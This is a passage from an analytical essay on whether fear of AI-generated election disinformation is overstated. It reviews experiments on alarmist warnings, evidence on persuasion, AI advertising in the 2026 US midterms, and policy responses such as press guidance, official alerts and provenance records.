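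The two experiments may have had different results because they offered different kinds of reassurance. The infographic stated that misinformation was rare and ineffective, and many people seem not to have believed it. The balanced article said the danger was real before describing its limits, and readers' sense of threat fell considerably. This supports the second of the three explanations, that people reacted against a message they found implausible. It counts against the third, because the balanced article also discussed disinformation at length and satisfaction did not fall.

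Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked participants to rate how important it is to accept an election result even if the winning side repeatedly used false information, a question closer to the CETaS warning. Neither article significantly changed their answers or their support for democracy as a system of government. The alarmist article did increase support for restricting speech online.

*Too Much Alarmism*, by Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues, reports an experiment with 2,300 people in Austria and 2,300 in the Czech Republic. It tested an alarmist message, a reassuring one and a balanced one that acknowledged the threat but emphasised what individuals can do. Compared with the other two, the alarmist message increased polarisation and made people see a greater threat to democracy. No message significantly affected satisfaction with democracy. These findings are preliminary, but the experiment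 was larger than either American one. Americans may also respond more strongly than Austrians and Czechs because misinformation is a partisan issue in the United States.

### Evidence about AI

Farooq, van den Hoogen and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Generating Concerns*, surveyed the same 2,929 people in the Netherlands, Germany and Poland three times through the 2024 European Parliament elections. They asked about AI-made election content people thought they had seen, their concern about AI, and how fair they considered the elections. People who reported seeing more of this content were more concerned about AI's threat to the integrity of the elections.

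Concern did not always go with lower trust, however. People who reported seeing AI-generated content in general tended to rate electoral integrity higher and to be more satisfied with democracy in the European Union, while those who reported seeing AI-generated disinformation tended to rate both modestly lower. People who notice AI content of all kinds may be more engaged in politics, and engaged people tend to be more satisfied. In the 2020 American survey by Nisbet and colleagues, for example, people who followed political news closely were more satisfied with democracy.

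Farooq and colleagues write that disinformation "eroded" these perceptions, but their survey measured what people thought they had seen, so it cannot separate the effect of AI fakes from the effect of fear of them. Someone who already distrusts elections may be quicker to label a post AI disinformation, and someone who has heard many warnings may mistake a genuine video for a deepfake, as participants did in the experiments on warnings. Reports of AI disinformation peaked just before the elections. The researchers suggest that the people who made the disinformation timed it strategically, but voters may also have been paying more attention by then.

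Jungherr and colleagues came closer to isolating that fear in a June 2024 experiment. They assigned 1,985 Americans to read one of three short texts about AI in campaigns, or nothing. One text described candidates from all parties using AI to make videos of their opponents saying or doing things they never said or did. Another described AI that helped with routine campaign work, and the third described AI that tailored messages to individual voters.

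People who read about fake videos were more worried about AI in campaigns and felt less in control of their own lives. Among them, 38% supported an immediate halt to developing and using powerful AI, compared with 29% of people who read nothing. But their view of how fair elections are did not change significantly.

The preprint *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) measured fairness with three statements that participants rated: "Elections in this country are conducted fairly", "Most campaigns compete fairly", and one about campaigns often breaking the law to win. Two of the three concern the conduct of campaigns, which the text about fake videos criticised, so any distrust of elections the text caused should have shown most clearly in those answers. Jungherr and his co-authors write in their discussion that deceptive use of AI "erodes public trust", but their measure of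 election fairness does not support this.

They then repeated the experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, this time attributing the fake videos to one party. Readers disapproved, even when the party was their own, but did not rate the accused party less favourably. People can therefore strongly disapprove of AI deception without much changing their opinions of the parties or of elections.

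The text about fake videos described candidates deceiving voters, while the warnings that concerned CETaS were about foreign interference or a threat to the result. A warning that someone may have changed the outcome of an election might do more damage. Jungherr and his co-authors also caution that repeated exposure could gradually weaken confidence in elections even though a single text did not.

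## Whether the fear is exaggerated, and how to warn voters

Babuta claims that fear of interference can be as damaging as interference itself, but the experiments on alarm measured only the effects of fear. They found that warnings make people doubt genuine recordings, with little or no loss of trust in elections. Fear could still be the larger harm if AI fakes do almost nothing. But if the fakes are a serious threat, much of the fear is justified, and telling voters to relax would be bad advice.

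### The case that AI's effect is overestimated

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay make the fullest case that the threat is small in *Don't Panic Yet*, published in July 2025. They accept that AI can produce convincing falsehoods cheaply, but argue that a falsehood changes an election only if voters see it, it changes what they think or do, and its effect is large enough to matter compared with everything else that shapes a vote.

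The main obstacle to spreading false content is getting voters to see it. Voters already receive more political messages than they can take in, and most rely on a few familiar sources for news. Research that Simon and Altay review finds that people see little false content on average, and that most of it reaches a small group who go looking for it. That group could already find plenty before generative AI. More realistic fakes do not necessarily spread further, because someone who wants to believe a story will accept an old photograph with a false caption. Viewers also judge a video partly by who shares it, so a poor-quality phone clip from the BBC will carry more weight than a polished one from a stranger.

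This assumes that fakes come from sources readers don't know. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a Clemson University researcher who said the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. Readers of those outlets would have seen the false stories in a publication they already trusted. A campaign can also pay for an audience. Simon and Altay concede that AI content could have more effect where few other messages circulate, which is the case in many local races.

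Their evidence on persuasion is stronger. Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the 2020 warning experiment, and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero, as it was in nine more experiments the pair ran themselves. In another trial, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout.

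These trials tested ordinary campaign messages, which opponents have time to answer, so they are weaker evidence about a forged recording that appears the night before a vote. Voters are also hard to persuade in general elections because most of them choose by party label, which voters in a primary can't do.

AI might make campaign messages more persuasive by tailoring them to each voter. Simon and Altay doubt this, citing experiments in which messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than its generic ones. Tailoring also requires detailed, current data about each voter, and a campaign still has to pay to reach voters, whichever model it uses. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so it is a poor guide to what newer models can write.

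Simon and Altay argue that party loyalty, social identity and politicians' own lies matter far more than AI. They worry that attention to AI distracts from more serious threats, such as voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials. But AI can contribute to that intimidation. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that misinformation was exposing officials to more threats of violence and that AI was part of the problem.

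A weak influence can also decide a close race. Each voter who switches from the leader to the rival narrows the gap by two votes, so a lead of 0.4 percentage points disappears if 1 voter in 500 switches. Simon and Altay's evidence makes a large national swing unlikely, but it cannot rule out a shift this small.

If media messages rarely change minds, as Simon and Altay argue, alarmist messages about AI should rarely change them either, which casts some doubt on the CETaS warning. Yet Simon and Altay list lower trust and lower satisfaction with democracy among the possible harms of alarmist talk. The two positions are consistent if the source of a message matters as much as they think, since fakes often come from strangers while warnings come from news outlets and officials whom many people believe. Even then, alarm would probably have only modest effects. They call the liar's dividend a real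 risk, but think AI may add little to it because politicians have always found ways to deny the truth.

### New uses since 2024

CETaS examined the direct threat from AI again in November 2025, after a year with more than 100 national elections. In *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, Stockwell (2025) identified financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation that is harder to debunk. He added that some political parties were making the problem worse, as were people who "poison" chatbots by planting false material in the data chatbots draw on.

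Some of these uses avoid the obstacles that Simon and Altay describe. Persuading people to stay home does not require changing whom they support, so evidence that campaigns rarely change candidate choice is less reassuring here. The tactic predates 2025. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. In *AI-pocalypse Now?*, Carr and Köhler (2024) note that the deception was quickly uncovered, and they judged AI disinformation that year to be rarer and less influential than widely expected. Quick exposure would be a weaker defence against fakes that are harder to debunk.

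Poisoned chatbots don't have to compete for the voter's attention, because the voter has asked the question. Their reach depends on how many people use chatbots for news. *Don't Panic Yet* puts the share at about 7% in a 2025 international survey, and it has probably grown since. Scams have the weakest connection to votes. They mainly cost victims money, although someone who loses savings to a forged video of a politician may well doubt that politician's genuine videos afterwards.

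The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed, one of the testers, writes that the chatbots consistently pushed back against common falsehoods, such as claims of rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. That is reassuring about well-known conspiracy theories, but less so about new false stories that somebody has planted for chatbots to find. Most of the chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves. A voter who asks one whether a clip is real may therefore end up more confused, or with a wrong answer to share. Follow-up tests in October found that chatbots would still make fake election images.

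### The 2026 midterms

Simon and Altay's argument also relied on campaigns being cautious. In 2024, most used AI for low-stakes work such as drafting emails. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, a November 2025 study found that campaigns were still wary of generative AI because they feared how the press and public would react. By the 2026 midterms, that restraint was fading. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had helped normalize the practice.

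The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count of ads that campaigns and outside groups made or enhanced with AI.

| Count published in 2026 | AI advertisements identified | Estimated spending to show them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | At least $137 million |

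The May and September figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The researchers followed news reports, searched for disclaimers and looked for signs of AI in the advertisements. They call the result an undercount, because AI use is often impossible to detect. But the list includes advertisements that AI only enhanced, so it is not a count of deepfakes.

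After the vote of 3 November, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a higher total, more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle. That puts the 2024 figure at about $60,000 or less, which is so small that almost any serious spending would look enormous next to it. Total spending on political advertisements is a better comparison. It had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the known AI advertisements accounted for less than 3% of it.

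Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the AI advertisements, according to Deck. Chris Walker (2026) reported in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that many of them showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. More than 70% of the AI videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Some viewers could therefore have mistaken invented scenes for real ones, though the missing labels do not show how many did.

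None of these figures measures an effect on votes. The main assessment since the election is *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas, and Republicans lost heavily elsewhere, so it is hard to believe that AI advertisements gave them a large advantage. But Talarico might have won by more without the advertisements, and the president's party usually loses ground in midterms whatever its advertising. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

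Public worry was high well before most of these advertisements appeared. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a Marist University poll from March 2026 in which 85% of Americans expected AI-made political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Campaigns' later use of AI showed that those respondents were largely right. The pollsters did not ask respondents whether they would trust the vote count. In September, Josephine Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts were concerned voters would begin to doubt real material as well as fall for fakes, a concern CETaS had raised before this campaign.

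### Persuasion in conversation

Advertisements are a limited test of AI's persuasive power because, unlike chatbots, they cannot answer a viewer's objections. In experiments that Simon and Altay review, conversations with chatbots reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and their prejudice toward undocumented immigrants. These results weaken any general claim that AI cannot change minds.

Simon and Altay suggest, however, that chatbots may persuade better when solid evidence supports their position. In the conspiracy experiment, the chatbot weakened belief in false theories but not in true ones, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra programme. But they acknowledge that a chatbot can pick out convenient facts to defend a dubious claim.

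The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbots, so these experiments cannot show that AI changed an election. A campaign must first get voters to talk to a chatbot. Simon and Altay report that this still cost more in 2025 than reaching voters by conventional methods. A Republican operative quoted in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) expected AI agents to phone voters and try to win them over. Voters can hang up, as many do when a human canvasser calls. If enough stayed on the line, though, Simon and Altay's evidence from conventional advertising would no longer be a good guide.

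### Warning voters without spreading doubt

The threat is therefore probably modest in most national elections, but it may be growing. If officials and journalists stay silent, voters may be unprepared for a forged recording or a false polling date, but general warnings may lead people to doubt genuine recordings too, as viewers of the Romney clip did.

Playing down the threat is also risky, so acknowledging a limited threat seems safer than exaggerating or denying it. If officials insisted that AI was no danger and a convincing fake then spread just before an election, people would have reason to doubt the next official reassurance, including a truthful one about the vote count. The evidence for this risk is indirect. In the American experiments on satisfaction with democracy, people responded better to an article that admitted the danger than to an infographic that called misinformation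 rare and harmless.

CETaS's proposals mostly favour specific information over general warnings. It wants guidance for the press on covering viral fakes, which would limit deception by keeping a fake from new audiences and limit alarm by keeping it in proportion. It proposes this partly because news accounts helped to spread the Secret Service deepfake even while correctly labelling it. In a small German experiment described in *Don't Panic Yet*, people who had seen deepfakes found all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them the content was fake. An outlet could therefore describe a fake in words, or show a still image with a mark across it, instead of replaying the clip. Corrections are still worth publishing, because Simon and Altay report that fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs, although they hardly change how people vote.

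CETaS favours a high threshold for official alerts, following the Canadian model. Since 2019, a panel of senior Canadian civil servants has been responsible for informing the public during a campaign if they judge that interference threatens a free and fair election. A high threshold avoids alarming voters with a stream of minor warnings but still allows officials to expose a dangerous deception. The panel made no announcement in the 2019 or 2021 elections, so those campaigns provide no evidence of how voters would react to one. News organisations later reported Chinese interference in both elections, and the government set up a public inquiry. AI was not the issue, but the episode illustrates how official silence can also lead to distrust.

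An alert also works only if officials learn of the fake quickly and voters believe them. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that cooperation between the US federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening before the midterms. Where voters see the national government as partisan, they might take its alert for a campaign move, which is one argument for letting civil servants decide whether to issue one.

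Provenance records, which show who made and edited a file, address confusion and exploitation. A camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record to the file, and if someone later alters the file without updating the record, the two no longer match. A politician who called a genuine, signed video a deepfake would then be easier to refute. The records are less useful for exposing fakes, because a forger can leave them out. The missing disclosures in the 2026 advertisements suggest that voluntary labelling achieves little. According to FiftyPlusOne, at least 29 US states have passed laws that ban or restrict AI in campaign advertisements.

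Wide use of provenance records could create a new kind of doubt. Many genuine recordings will have no record, either because the phone did not create one or because a website removed it. If voters learn to expect a record, they may wrongly dismiss a leaked video that lacks one. The records also would not help much against false denials of written reports, which were the denials that worked best in the American experiments on the liar's dividend.

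Teaching is meant to reduce deception and confusion. Tips with example images have the best experimental support, though the benefit may fade as fakes improve. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are already good at telling true news from false but tend to be too sceptical of true news. A course that only teaches people to spot fakes could worsen that tendency. Teachers could include genuine items that look suspicious and reward students for accepting them.

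Giving researchers access to platform data, as CETaS requests, could show which harms are large enough to need protection against, though it would not protect voters directly. In an experiment that Simon and Altay describe, researchers with such access removed political advertisements from some Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. They found no effect on turnout, views of the candidates or the perceived legitimacy of the election. Researchers could run a similar experiment that hides known AI fakes from some users and news stories about deepfakes from others, then ask all of them after the election whether they trusted the count.
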